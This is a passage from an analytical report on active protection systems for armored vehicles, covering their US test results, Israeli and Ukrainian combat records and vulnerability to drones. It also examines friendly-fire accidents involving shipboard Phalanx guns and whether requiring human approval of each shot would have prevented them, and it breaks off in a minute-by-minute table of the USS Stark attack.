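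A guided missile that flies at the same speed from 3 km away takes 12 seconds. It still crosses the last 20 meters in 0.08 seconds, and the interception must still be timed to within a few milliseconds. But the crew could use the rest of the time to reverse behind a wall or release smoke, for example. They could even approve the engagement in advance and leave only the timing to the computer. That would require a radar that detects the missile early enough. Dean gives a detection range of 1.5 km for Iron Fist, the Israeli system that the US Army chose for its Bradley infantry vehicles, and this would leave six seconds.

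No person could react fast enough to stop a grenade or a close-range shot, but for a missile fired from 3 km, that is true only in the last moment of its flight. This difference doesn't help the crew much, because they don't know which kind of attack will come next, and a system that waits for approval would be useless against a grenade.

Tank shells leave even less time to react. Труд's *Най-новата партида руски танкове Т-90М е с подобрена система за активна защита*, a Bulgarian report based on the magazine Military Watch, states that Arena-M can stop munitions traveling at up to 1,000 meters a second at a distance of 50 meters. The original Arena reportedly needed 0.07 seconds to react, and a shell at that top speed travels 70 meters in that time. If Arena-M has the same reaction time and intercepts at 50 meters, its radar has to detect the shell at least 120 meters away.

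The German manufacturer Rheinmetall claims a far shorter reaction time for its StrikeShield, 560 microseconds from detection to engagement. A grenade moves 14 centimeters in that time. StrikeShield can react so fast partly because it has fixed charges all around the vehicle and sets off the one nearest the munition, so it doesn't have to turn a launcher.

### Near or far

The main choice in designing an APS is how far from the vehicle to stop the munition. The table compares five designs.

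| System | What it uses | Where it stops the munition | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drozd | Rockets that burst into fragments | A set distance in front of the tank | Covers only about 60 degrees |
| Arena-M | A directed charge from one of up to 12 cassettes around the turret | Up to 50 m away, by Russian claims | Few shots, and no radar at the rear |
| Trophy | A plate that throws a cluster of penetrators | About 10 m away or more | Heavy, and sends metal outward |
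| Iron Fist | A grenade that explodes next to the munition | Short of the vehicle | Depends on a working fuze and a powered launcher |
| Iron Curtain | Charges that fire up or down along the vehicle's side | Centimeters from the vehicle | The armor takes most of what is left |

Stopping a warhead farther out gives its jet and fragments room to spread before they reach the armor. But the interceptor has to cross ground where soldiers on foot may be standing, and it needs a clear line to the munition. Dean points out that close-in designs do better in towns and forests, where walls and trees block that line. Artis, the American company that makes Iron Curtain, also wants the warhead to burn instead of detonating, which would be less dangerous to people nearby.

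American tests showed a drawback to this approach. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reviews weapon tests independently of the armed services. It reported in fiscal year 2018 that even when Iron Curtain intercepted the munition, it regularly damaged the armor of the Stryker, a wheeled troop carrier, or failed to keep damage from reaching it. The Army would have had to add armor to the vehicle to use the system. The Army also found that Iron Curtain had trouble in low light and simulated rain, and it turned to other systems. Dean reports that the Army gave a milder explanation in public, saying the system was viable but not mature enough.

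Iron Fist is lighter and uses blast. Its maker, Elbit, claims that the heavier version of Iron Fist can also counter the solid darts that Drozd could not stop. The blast tips a dart slightly, so it strikes the armor at an angle and penetrates much less. The idea is attractive because it needs only a small push, but the US Army tested a different version.

Weight is a problem for all of these systems. Leonardo DRS lists Trophy at 820 kg, but DOT&E puts the total added to an Abrams tank at about 5,000 pounds (2.3 metric tons) in most years and at 8,600 pounds in one. The difference presumably includes mounts, extra plating and counterweights. The estimated weight of Iron Fist on the Bradley rose from 450 pounds in 2017 to 1,780 in 2022. An older version of the Bradley also could not generate enough electricity to run Iron Fist.

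### The American tests

The US Army wanted protection for its tanks in Europe quickly. In October 2016 it ordered the purchase of existing systems for one armored brigade, and in February 2017 it approved trials of Trophy on the Abrams, Iron Fist on the Bradley and Iron Curtain on the Stryker. The first Trophy trials took place at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama from April to July 2017. DOT&E describes 46 live-fire events:

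- **Basic capability, 29 events.** These checked what the manufacturer said Trophy could do. Seven of them also collected data on fragments that could hurt soldiers nearby.
- **Harder conditions, 8 events.** Three had two munitions arriving together, two had the tank partly behind cover, one had foliage, and two had scrap metal on the ground that could confuse the radar.
- **Movement, 9 events.** The testers fired inert rounds at a Marine Corps Abrams with the vehicle or turret moving.

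Trophy intercepted two of the three classes of threat. DOT&E did not publicly name the third. The Army bought the system to stop guided missiles, rocket-propelled grenades and recoilless-rifle rounds, so a failure against any of these would be serious.

DOT&E had little confidence even in the good results. Testers fired most of the shots at a hull and turret with no working engine, on a test range in mild conditions. The Army postponed the tests in rain and in towns. Steel plates replaced the tank's real armor, so nobody could measure how badly a crew would have been hurt after a successful interception.

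A more troubling problem is that the manufacturer, Rafael, adjusted test events, set exclusion zones and installed software fixes beforehand. In the basic tests, the program manager changed or dropped any event in which Rafael did not expect Trophy to succeed. A success rate from tests selected this way mainly measures how well the manufacturer can predict its product's performance. DOT&E concluded that any reported performance was probably optimistic.

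Trophy also unbalanced the turret. In June 2017, crews could not turn it by hand on slopes steeper than 5 degrees, and the powered drive struggled above 8 degrees. By September the Army had found ways to reduce the problem enough for combat. Trophy also replaced some of the tank's reactive armor, explosive tiles that disrupt a shaped charge on contact, so the tank gave up some of its old protection for the new. The test office wanted the Army to verify the trade-off in the next phase. The trade newspaper Defense Daily interpreted the office's position more strongly, as meaning that Trophy might not be worth its weight.

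In March 2018, eight months before the second phase of testing began, the Army decided to equip four brigades with Trophy instead of one. In the second phase, according to DOT&E, the Army and Marine Corps fired 62 times, this time with rain, concrete walls and cluttered backgrounds, and Army staff operated Trophy without the manufacturer's help. They fired inert grenades at working tanks, and live rockets and missiles at an empty tank that ran on a generator. A platoon at Fort Bliss, Texas, also took Trophy through maneuvers and gunnery, and testers then fired four inert grenades to check that it was still calibrated. The platoon had no equipment to simulate Trophy's effect in mock battles, so its crews learned little about how to fight with it.

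In fiscal year 2022 the Army tested Trophy on the newest version of the Abrams, firing 39 more live and inert shots at a fully working tank. Some came amid gunfire, with other vehicles nearby or the turret turning. DOT&E's *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley* concluded that Trophy intercepted most of the threats in basic conditions and that the tank's armor handled the debris. It also found the same deficiencies as on the previous version. The most recent public assessment, DOT&E's *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Packages (SEPs) and Active Protection System (APS)*, from fiscal year 2023, found Trophy effective "with exceptions for certain range conditions and engagement profiles". The details are in classified reports of June 2020 and March 2023.

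"Most" could mean 60 percent or 95 percent. Trophy did not stop all 39 munitions in the last series, and even if it had, the result would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7 percent. The tests do show that Trophy works on an American tank without its manufacturer operating it, and that a weakness known by 2020 was still there in 2022, though the public doesn't know what it is.

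DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* and *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) list no article on the Abrams, the Bradley or their protection systems. The Army has ended further upgrades of the current Abrams in favor of a new version, the M1E3, which is to have an active protection system built in from the start. The War Zone's *Next-Gen M1 Abrams Tank's Active Protection System, Autoloader Development* reported that the Army had delayed the start of this work to fiscal year 2025.

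Trophy did better than its competitors. Iron Fist's first tests in 2018 went badly because many of its interceptors failed to explode and the launcher lost power. Elbit redesigned it, and it performed better in 2022 but still had deficiencies. Elbit changed the software and calibration so often during those tests that DOT&E declined to judge how effective Iron Fist was. The Bradley also has thinner armor than the Abrams, so Iron Fist has to destroy warheads more completely than Trophy does to give the same protection. As of the 2022 assessment, the Army planned to approve Iron Fist for 138 Bradleys in fiscal year 2026 if it found the money. The Army tried two more systems on the Stryker after Iron Curtain, including a lighter version of Trophy, but chose neither.

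### The Israeli record

Israel has used Trophy on Merkava tanks since August 2009, and the system made its first combat interception in March 2011. ASDNews' *Final Trophy Active Protection Systems Delivered to US Army* (2021), which carries a company release, claims "numerous" combat interceptions since then, with no injuries to crews or soldiers on foot and no damage to vehicles. It also cites more than 5,000 successful field tests and a million operating hours.

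These figures come from the seller and cover less than a buyer would want to know. The claim about injuries and damage covers only interceptions that Trophy made, so a missile it failed to stop would not count against it. The operating hours are some evidence of reliability and few false alarms, since a system that fired at birds would be unlikely to stay switched on for a million hours. They are little evidence of how well it intercepts missiles, because nobody is shooting at the tank during most of those hours. By June 2026, Rafael was claiming more than two million hours and more than 2,000 vehicles, according to the Hungarian news site hirado.hu.

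The Israeli military estimates that Trophy intercepted thousands of Kornet missiles and rocket-propelled grenades, at a rate of about 85 percent, during the war that began in October 2023 (Greenberg, 2026, *New Trophy deal expands defensive suite’s Leopard 2 A8 tank user base*). The Kornet is a Russian-designed guided missile with a powerful warhead.

An 85 percent interception rate would cut the number of hits by a factor of nearly seven, but a tank under repeated fire would still be in danger. If each interception is independent, a tank that faces four munitions has about a 52 percent chance of stopping them all. The 85 percent estimate is easier to believe than a claim of perfection, and it fits the American finding that Trophy stops most threats but not all.

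The 85 percent estimate is a good measure of protection if the military counted every munition fired at a tank with Trophy. If it counted only the munitions that Trophy tried to stop, the estimate leaves out attacks that the system never recognized, and the real protection was worse. This difference matters a great deal for drones, which the estimate doesn't mention.

### Drones and attacks from above

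On 7 October 2023, Hamas used drones to drop small munitions onto Merkava tanks. Trophy did not stop them, though The War Zone's *Trophy Armored Vehicle Protection System Gains New Ability To Defeat Drones* notes it is unclear whether the systems were switched on. Israeli crews soon put metal screens over their turrets, as Russian and Ukrainian crews had already done.

Trophy's designers expected soldiers on the ground to fire missiles and rockets, which arrive fairly level. The system's radars and launchers cover the full circle around the tank but only part of the sky above it. A grenade that falls straight down comes through this gap and hits the roof, where the armor is thinnest. Other designs share this weakness. Dean notes that the heavier Iron Fist can stop loitering munitions (drones that circle before diving at a target) only if they don't dive too steeply.

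Drones are also difficult to stop because they fly slowly. A first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, might approach at 25 meters a second, and Drozd ignored anything slower than 70 meters a second. Like the minimum speed in Phalanx's target criteria, this limit screens out harmless objects, and lowering it far enough to include drones would also include many of those objects. Drones can turn and hover, which makes it harder to predict where they will strike by extending their path forward. Their plastic bodies also reflect little of the radar's signal.

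A drone flying at 25 meters a second takes four seconds to cover the last 100 meters, ten times as long as the grenade. Recognizing the drone is a much bigger problem than reacting in time, because the simple tests of speed and heading that work well on rockets do poorly on an object that flies like a large bird.

In October 2024 Rafael presented a version of Trophy that could stop attacks from above. The company's video shows the system destroying a target drone, with larger explosions than the older version produced. Rafael would not explain how the new version worked or when it had introduced it.

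In June 2026 Rafael's European joint venture, EuroTrophy, went further at an arms fair in Paris. According to hirado.hu, it showed a Leopard 2 tank with three additions:

- **A new radar.** StormGuard works in the X band, at wavelengths of about 3 centimeters, while the existing WindGuard works in the S band, at about 10. A shorter wavelength gives a narrower beam from an antenna of the same size, which helps the radar follow many small, slow targets.
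- **Interceptor drones.** Two launchers at the back of the turret hold four each. Trophy's original interceptor still deals with missiles and grenades.
- **A link to a gun.** Trophy can pass a target's position to a remotely controlled gun mount on the same tank.

Elbit demonstrated a similar combination in late 2026. 24 Канал's *Три рубежі оборони*, a Ukrainian report on the event, describes 30-millimeter guns with shells that explode near a drone, an interceptor drone named Iron Hawk, and Iron Fist as the last layer. Elbit confirmed that it had delivered some of this equipment but did not say which parts. The report also points out that calling Iron Hawk "autonomous" doesn't explain what its operator decides. It is also unclear whether Trophy's link to a gun fires it automatically or just points it for a gunner.

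Trophy's original interceptor fires only when a munition has almost reached the vehicle, and by then there is little doubt that it is an attack. Adding guns or interceptor drones to an APS lets it engage objects earlier and farther away, which protects the tank better but requires judging whether an object is attacking.

Soldiers with older equipment have not waited for these upgrades. In November 2026, German troops in Lithuania cut steel mesh with grinders and bolted it above the turret of a Leopard 2 that already had Trophy. Militarnyi's *Improvised Cage Armor Installed on a German Leopard 2 Tank with Trophy* (2026) explains that they wanted protection against small drones diving at the roof, which Trophy was not designed to stop.

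In Soha's *Hệ thống phòng vệ chủ động Arena-M của Nga vượt trội*, a Vietnamese article, the Russian analyst Yuri Lyamin says that Trophy intercepted guided missiles in Lebanon but did not respond to FPV drones at all. This is the only source that describes how Trophy performed against drones there. Lyamin was arguing that Russia's own system was better, so his account isn't independent evidence, though it fits Trophy's known limits.

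### Arena-M in Ukraine

Russia has a strong reason to defend its vehicles against drones. Centrum.cz's *Video ukazuje, jak ruská Arena-M sestřelila dron* cites an estimate by the British research institute RUSI that drones account for 60 to 70 percent of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment. In 2025, Russian engineers gave Arena-M new software with an anti-drone mode, which lets the radar and computer accept targets with a wider range of sizes and speeds. According to Russian accounts, the radar alternates between this mode and one for missiles and shells.

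Russian specialists disagreed about whether the system would work against drones, according to tportal's Croatian report *Rusi tvrde da su pronašli odgovor na najopasnije ukrajinsko oružje*. In late 2025 the defense analyst Viktor Murakhovsky argued that the radar had trouble detecting and classifying small plastic drones. Andrei Tarasenko, a historian of armored vehicles, replied that every FPV drone carries a metal warhead, and that if the radar could not detect that, the sensors had a more serious fault. His reply does not address the harder part of Murakhovsky's objection, which is telling a drone from other things near the tank.

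The first public evidence of Russia's Arena-M in combat comes from УНН's *Первый боевой дебют российской системы "Арена-М" против FPV-дронов завершился неудачей* (2026), a Ukrainian report from July. It describes a drone hitting a T-72B3A tank near Donetsk while the tank's Arena-M did not respond. The system may have failed to recognize the drone, or it may have been off. Crews reportedly switch Arena-M on when they move between shelter and firing positions, so a tank fitted with it isn't always protected.

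Analysts at Janes judged that a video from the end of July is probably the first publicly documented case of Arena-M destroying an FPV drone. The video appears to come from the fight that Euromaidan Press reported, in which Arena-M shot down seven drones before others destroyed the tank. 24 Канал's *Російський танк навчили відбивати FPV* (2026) likewise reports that Ukrainian crews needed several drones to use up the system's interceptors.

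If Arena-M did shoot down seven, it should have had charges left from a full load of twelve. Perhaps some shots missed, or the tank started with fewer. The cassettes are also spread around the turret, so repeated attacks from one side could use up the charges there while others remain. In any of these cases, Arena-M forced the attackers to use more munitions but did not save the tank. The Conflict Intelligence Team, which investigates the war using public material, warned that one video is not enough to judge the system's effectiveness.

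Ukrainian drone pilots can adapt fairly easily by sending a second wave as soon as the first has drawn fire, or by approaching from behind, where Arena-M has no radar. Drones are so much cheaper than tanks that losing a dozen to destroy one tank is still worthwhile for the attacker. Attacks by many drones are therefore a bigger problem for Arena-M than any single drone, and better recognition alone won't solve it.

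Russia showed the system publicly at its Tsentr-2026 exercise. The government newspaper Российская газета reported in *Танковая "Арена" в новой версии будет очередями бить по роям вражеских дронов* (2026) that T-90M tanks shot down large numbers of drones while driving and firing their main guns. The exercise's organizers chose how many drones to send and from which direction. According to the headline, a future version will fire in bursts at swarms. Bursts would raise the chance of hitting each drone but would use up the twelve cassettes faster, unless the new version carries many more.

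## When have shipboard guns hit friendly ships, aircraft or people?

At sea, Phalanx has hit more friendly ships and aircraft than hostile missiles. Five accidents between 1983 and 1996 are publicly known. Two people died, a burst hit an American battleship, a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft, and a cruiser moored in Pearl Harbor fired two rounds over Hawaii. Only one of the five accidents happened in combat. Crews have fired these guns at practice targets for decades but have only one confirmed firing at a real missile, which helps explain why most of the accidents happened outside combat.

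### Debris from a successful shot

On 10 February 1983, the frigate USS Antrim was practicing with its Phalanx off the East Coast of the United States against a drone that flew at the ship as a missile would. The gun hit the drone at close range, as intended, but wreckage bounced off the sea and struck the ship, and the drone's leftover fuel started a fire. A civilian instructor aboard died.

Navy Times' *Cruiser sailors awarded for heroism after drone strike* (2015) describes the accident in one sentence, as a target drone striking the frigate and killing a civilian. In the fuller version, the gun hit the drone and the pieces struck the frigate, but the one-sentence description could suggest that the gun missed.

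Destroying a drone does little to slow the wreckage. Suppose a drone is flying at 200 meters a second, 10 meters above the water, when the gun breaks it up. Ignoring air resistance, the pieces travel almost 290 meters in the 1.4 seconds they take to fall to the sea. If the gun destroys the drone closer than that, pieces can reach the ship without touching the water. From a little farther out, they can skip off the surface, as happened with the Antrim. The original specification required Phalanx to stop missiles at least 210 meters away, so a gun could meet that requirement and still leave the ship in the path of the debris.

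A drone can also damage a ship when nobody destroys it. In November 2013, one flew into the cruiser USS Chancellorsville off southern California and caused more than $30 million in damage, mostly to a computer room that the Navy had just refitted. According to Claims Journal (2014), two sailors had minor injuries, and the Navy blamed human error and a malfunctioning control system. In its report, the Navy recommended administrative action against the captain and three of the crew for not doing enough to stop the drone, and also found that the control tower at the Point Mugu naval base was slow to react. Since a destroyed drone killed a man on the Antrim, these accidents are little evidence of which outcome is usually worse, but a crew can't assume that holding fire is the safe choice.

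### A ship behind the target

The second death came on 11 October 1989, during a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. (Some later accounts give 13 October, but newspapers had already reported the death by then.) The amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso hit a drone with its Phalanx. As the drone fell, the gun, still classifying it as a threat, fired again. Rounds struck the bridge of the assault ship USS Iwo Jima, killing the ship's navigator, a 32-year-old lieutenant commander, and injuring another sailor.

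The second burst was a false engagement, since a wrecked drone is no longer a threat. But the gun detects a kill only from the target's motion, and a drone falling toward the ship can meet the same targeting criteria as an intact one. To tell the two apart, the gun would have needed a bigger change in the drone's motion or a longer wait before firing again, and waiting is risky if the target is a live missile.

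The drone's fall also lowered the line of fire to the level of other ships. For example, if a drone is 1 km from the gun and a ship is 2 km away in the same direction, rounds that miss the drone while it is at 100 meters pass nearly 200 meters above the ship, allowing for bullet drop. Once the drone has fallen to 20 meters, rounds that miss it pass at a height of roughly 25 meters, about the height of a large ship's bridge. The actual distances that day may have been quite different, but any target that falls into the sea lowers the line of fire in the same way.

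USS Jarrett's accident in the Gulf War also involved a friendly ship behind the target. On 25 February 1991, several American and British warships were off Faylakah Island, which Iraqi forces occupied. Iraq fired Silkworm missiles at the battleship USS Missouri, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot one down with a missile. The Missouri also fired chaff, a cloud of metal strips that reflects radar and draws missiles away. The Phalanx on the frigate Jarrett, two or three miles off the Missouri's port side, fired a short burst at the chaff.

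The Missouri's former second-in-command estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. They struck a bulkhead above the deck where Japan surrendered in 1945. Three bounced off and left dents, and one went through thin metal and passed through a guest cabin. Nobody was hurt. At two or three miles, the bullets were well beyond the gun's effective range, but bullets remain dangerous far past that range.

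The Pentagon published two versions of its account, which describe the cause differently. *TAB H* attributes the burst to an "anomaly" in the gun. In *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, apparently a later revision, the gun "malfunctioned" "for some reason". Neither description explains much, but both versions belong to an investigation into soldiers' exposure to depleted uranium, the heavy metal in some armor-piercing rounds, so the investigators had little reason to ask how the gun had chosen its target. They didn't even confirm that the rounds contained depleted uranium.

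Accounts also conflict about the gun's mode. Both Pentagon versions put it in "automatic engagement" mode, which would mean it fired without anyone approving the shot. Other accounts put it in an automatic target-acquisition mode. If that means the gun found and tracked the target by itself but left the shot to the crew, someone on the Jarrett fired it. The Pentagon's wording is better evidence because it comes from an official investigation. Still, the only witness the Pentagon mentions served on the Missouri, and he wouldn't have seen the Jarrett's control panel.

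If everything had worked, the system should have rejected the chaff, because a chaff cloud drifts with the wind, far more slowly than a missile flies, and should fail the minimum-speed test. The radar may have measured the cloud's speed wrongly, as the original Phalanx radar did with some helicopters, or the gun may have picked up the chaff cartridge in flight, before it burst. Either explanation would fit "malfunctioned" or "anomaly", and nobody has published the data that could settle the question.

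The Missouri's own Phalanx correctly did not fire during the same attack, though it used the same kind of criteria as the Phalanx that wrongly fired from a ship a few miles away.

### The aircraft instead of the target

On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 Intruder, a two-seat attack aircraft, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The aircraft was towing a target for the ship's two Phalanx guns during RIMPAC, a large multinational exercise. *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* (Newdick, 2021) reconstructs the incident.

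The aircraft approached the ship from the left at 700 feet and 340 knots, in clear weather. It was towing a target about six feet long on a cable, made of radar-reflecting material so that the gun could lock on easily. The exercise tested how fast the crew could identify the aircraft, find the target behind it, and fire at the target. The gun, firing 50 rounds a second, hit the aircraft instead. Its engines caught fire, the hydraulics failed, and it began to spin. Both men ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up within minutes. The pilot needed surgery for cuts to his face, and the other man had only scrapes.

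Officials first suspected a mechanical fault in the gun, but the investigation concluded that the Yugiri's gunnery officer had mistakenly ordered it to fire before the aircraft had left the area in which Phalanx could engage it. In the meantime, Japan temporarily banned live ammunition in exercises. American officials played the accident down, and President Clinton accepted a Japanese apology.

Newdick reports two very different lengths for the cable. American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese defense official said that the cable was only 100 meters long. The difference affects who was to blame:

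| | Cable of 2.5 miles (4 km) | Cable of 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Time between the aircraft and the target passing the ship | 23 s | 0.6 s |
| Where the aircraft is when the target is 2 km short of the ship | 2 km past it and flying away | 1.9 km short of it and still approaching |
| Was there a safe moment to order fire at the target? | Yes | Probably not |

With the long cable, the officer had to wait until the aircraft had passed the ship. If he gave the order while the aircraft was still 1.5 km short of the ship, he was about 20 seconds early. With the short cable, the aircraft and target would have been within the gun's range at the same time, and most of the blame would belong to the people who planned the exercise. The finding that he fired too early makes much more sense with the American figure.

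The gun probably also contributed to the mistake. An A-6 flying low toward the ship at 175 meters a second, about the speed of a slow anti-ship missile, would meet all the gun's target criteria, and the mount probably couldn't recognize it as friendly. In some accounts, the gun locked on to the aircraft from the start, while in others it picked up the towed target and then followed the cable forward. Either way, a person gave the order to fire, but the radar and computer aimed the gun.

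"Ordered the gun to fire" could mean two things. The officer may have approved a shot at a particular track the system recommended, in which case he approved the wrong object. Or he may have released the gun to automatic, expecting it to find the target, in which case he decided only when to switch it on and the gun selected the aircraft. Published summaries blame him without specifying which he did, so the Yugiri incident is not a clear example of manual error.

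People have made similar mistakes without an automatic gun. Military Times' *Fishing crew details mistaken attack by DDG* (2013) describes how the destroyer USS The Sullivans fired at a fishing boat, the Zig-Zag, during practice against a towed target. The boat was at anchor, while the real target was moving behind a vessel that the boat's captain estimated was eight miles away. Two retired warship captains, who had no inside knowledge of the case, thought that several safety measures must have failed. The article does not identify the weapon. If it had been a Phalanx in its automatic mode against aircraft and missiles, the minimum-speed test should have ruled out an anchored boat. Automatic criteria can sometimes prevent a mistake that people make, but only when the friendly object does not behave like a missile.

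### Rounds left in the gun

On 5 May 1994, the cruiser USS Lake Erie was moored in Pearl Harbor when its port-side Phalanx went off by accident and fired two rounds made of depleted uranium. Sailors were testing the gun's firing circuit as part of routine maintenance, and the accident did not involve choosing a target. The Navy believes the rounds landed in undeveloped mountains near Aiea, a town on the edge of the harbor, and it received no reports of injury or damage.

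The Navy's lawyers investigated and found that the crew had not properly carried out the inspections required before and after firing. Nobody had noticed that two rounds were still in the ammunition drive. The test was safe only if the gun was empty, so one earlier mistake was enough to cause the accident, without any fault in the radar or software.

An aircraft gun had caused a much worse accident of the same kind in 1988. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Accidental Firing of Gun Kills Sailor, Damages 6 Planes on Carrier Nimitz*, the gun of an A-7E attack aircraft fired during routine maintenance on the carrier USS Nimitz. A round hit another aircraft and started a fire that damaged six aircraft in all, and a sailor died. The A-7E carries the same 20-millimeter Vulcan cannon that Phalanx uses, but a pilot fires it in combat, so servicing a loaded gun is dangerous whether or not the weapon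 is automatic.

The deadliest accident cited in discussions of automatic guns happened on land in October 2007, when a twin-barreled 35-millimeter Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla. Because the gun can aim by computer, some early press coverage suggested a software fault, and the accident became a popular example of a robot weapon out of control. Later accounts of the official inquiry point to a mechanical failure. The public evidence doesn't establish that the gun's computer selected the soldiers as a target, or even that the gun was under computer control when it fired. The accident is good evidence that a powerful gun needs a physical stop to keep it from swinging toward people, but weak evidence about the dangers of automatic target selection.

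### Would a person's approval have prevented these accidents?

The five naval cases have different causes, and three seem to have more than one. The last column is about a rule requiring a person to approve each shot.

| Accident | What failed | Harm | Would approval have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antrim, 1983 | Debris | One death and a fire | No |
| El Paso and Iwo Jima, 1989 | Target criteria, with a ship behind the target | One death, one injury | Possibly |
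| Jarrett and Missouri, 1991 | Probably target criteria, with a ship behind the target | Slight damage | Possibly |
| Lake Erie, 1994 | Maintenance | None reported | No |
| Yugiri, 1996 | A human order, and perhaps target criteria | Aircraft lost, two injured | No, because an officer gave the order |

On the Antrim, any operator would have approved the shot, because destroying the drone was the purpose of the exercise. Waiting for approval would have let the drone get closer and made the debris more dangerous. On the Lake Erie, people started the test themselves.

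The El Paso incident is the best case for requiring an operator's approval to fire. The first burst had already hit the drone, and an operator watching it fall might well have refused to fire again, particularly if he knew that the Iwo Jima was behind it. But the rule would have to require approval for each burst. If one approval let the gun fire until the target registered as destroyed, the gun would still have fired the second burst.

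Requiring the operator to approve firing would have been much more useful than letting the operator stop the gun. A drone that starts to fall from 50 meters reaches the sea in about three seconds. If an operator needs one second to notice the second burst and call hold fire, a gun of the type then in service has already fired 50 rounds. A gun that needs approval doesn't fire while the operator hesitates, so the ship is safe, and the delay does no harm in an exercise with no real missile in the air.

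Whether an operator on the Jarrett would have approved a recommendation to fire depends on how calm he would have been. He would have known that the Missouri was nearby, which the gun did not take into account, and he might have heard that it was firing chaff. But Iraq had just fired real missiles, so he would also have been expecting one and would have found the recommendation very persuasive.

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea while defending a carrier group against Houthi drones and missiles. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship mistook the jet, which was returning to the carrier, for an anti-ship cruise missile. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* gives the investigation's timings. Between 11:25 and 11:26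 p.m., the ship fired long-range missiles at two friendly jets. One missile hit its target, and the other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. The crew also considered a third jet a possible threat but did not fire at it. The first clear warning from outside the cruiser came when a legal officer elsewhere in the group noticed that other systems marked one of the supposed missiles as friendly.

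The Gettysburg's crew had more information than a Phalanx mount has, including reports from other ships, and still fired twice. That is a good reason not to assume that an operator on the Jarrett would have kept the burst from hitting the Missouri. Human approval can still help, though. The crew left one jet alone, and an automatic gun that measured only speed and heading might have fired at all three if they had come close enough.

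In both cases with a ship behind the target, blocking the gun from firing toward that ship would probably have been a better safeguard. The gun could not have hit the Iwo Jima or the Missouri, and it could still have fired without delay in every other direction. The drawback is that a missile could approach from the blocked side. That risk is absent in an exercise but was real off Faylakah Island, though Iraq was not aiming at the Jarrett.

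One of the two people who died might have lived if someone had needed to approve each burst, and would almost certainly have lived if the gun had been unable to fire toward his ship. The other would have died under either rule unless the drone's course had kept its wreckage clear of the Antrim.

### Why these cases don't give an accident rate

An accident rate needs a complete count of accidents and a measure of how much the guns were in use, and neither is public.

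The count is certainly incomplete. Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Navy Surface Ship Accidents Since World War II* lists accidents that killed people or cost the Navy a ship, but it omits both the Antrim accident and the 1989 death on the Iwo Jima. Its stated exclusions, which cover single sailors lost overboard and many accidents on aircraft carriers, don't explain these omissions. The list includes other accidents that killed only one person, as well as a 1990 steam leak that killed ten people on the Iwo Jima. If the Navy's own historians missed two deaths, they and others have probably missed accidents in which nobody died.

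A list of this kind also excludes minor accidents. The burst that hit the Missouri and the two rounds from the Lake Erie would not qualify, since nobody died and the Navy lost no ship. Yet an analyst would want to count harmless accidents too, because whether a stray round kills someone is largely luck. Four bullets hit the Missouri without hurting anyone, while stray fire killed the Iwo Jima's navigator.

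All five accidents involve Phalanx, and four of the ships that fired were American. Comparable accidents with Goalkeeper, the AK-630 or China's guns don't seem to be publicly documented. Those guns may be safer, or the navies that use them may publish less.

Nobody has published how many hours ships spend with the gun in automatic mode, or how many practice shots they fire. Years in service are a poor substitute, because a gun on standby or in port is rarely in a position to shoot at anything. If an average of 500 Phalanx mounts were in use over 40 years, five accidents would be one per 4,000 mount-years of service. The rate for a ship under threat, with the gun in automatic mode and friendly forces nearby, could be thousands of times higher.

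Only the Jarrett's accident happened under those conditions. With just one accident, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average number over the same period runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. Even if the Navy released the hours, the highest estimate of the accident rate would therefore be about 200 times the lowest.

All five accidents happened in the first 17 years after Phalanx entered service. At that rate, about nine more should have come to light in the 30 years since, but there is no well-documented case of a shipboard Phalanx hitting a friendly ship or aircraft after 1996. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain that. Better radars may have helped, and Newdick thinks the cameras on newer mounts help crews recognize friendly aircraft. Navies may also have made their exercises safer, fired fewer live rounds, or become less open about accidents.

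## Why have warships been hit with their automatic defenses switched off?

Crews have good reason to keep an automatic gun from firing by itself, since it can hit friendly ships and aircraft. But missiles hit the American frigate USS Stark in 1987 and the Israeli corvette INS Hanit in 2006 while their missile defenses were on standby or off, killing 41 sailors in total. Official inquiries examined the two attacks. In both cases the officers thought an attack very unlikely, friendly aircraft were a routine sight, and the captain was mistaken about how ready his ship was.

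### USS Stark, minute by minute

In May 1987 the Stark was patrolling the central Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. Iraqi jets regularly flew down the Gulf to attack shipping, and American crews had grown used to them. The jets had flown 330 such missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, according to an account in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. The account describes Iraq as practically an ally of the United States.

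On the evening of 17 May, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocets, French-made sea-skimming missiles, at the Stark. Both hit the port side, killing 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, and the U.S. Navy (2018) has released a copy with the opinions blacked out. The times in the table come from the investigation's findings of fact. Some of the distances, which are in nautical miles, come from *Proceedings*.

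| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:15 p.m. | Captain Glenn Brindel visits the combat information center. He tells the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's defense in his absence, to keep a close eye on an Iraqi aircraft heading south. |
| 8:50 | The sailor who operates the Phalanx goes to the toilet. A senior technician gave him permission, but nobody tells the tactical action officer. |
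| 8:57 | Brindel leaves the bridge for his cabin. |
| 8:58 | The ship's radar picks up the aircraft 70 miles away. |
| 9:02 | The aircraft's radar locks on to the ship for several seconds. |
| 9:03 | With the aircraft 43 miles away, a radar operator asks to send it a standard warning. The tactical action officer tells him to wait. |
| 9:05 | The aircraft turns toward the ship from 32.5 miles. Nobody notices. |
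| 9:07 | It fires the first missile from 22.5 miles. A lookout reports a bright light on the horizon, which the crew takes for a ship. The tactical action officer notices the turn and sends for Brindel, but nobody can reach him. |
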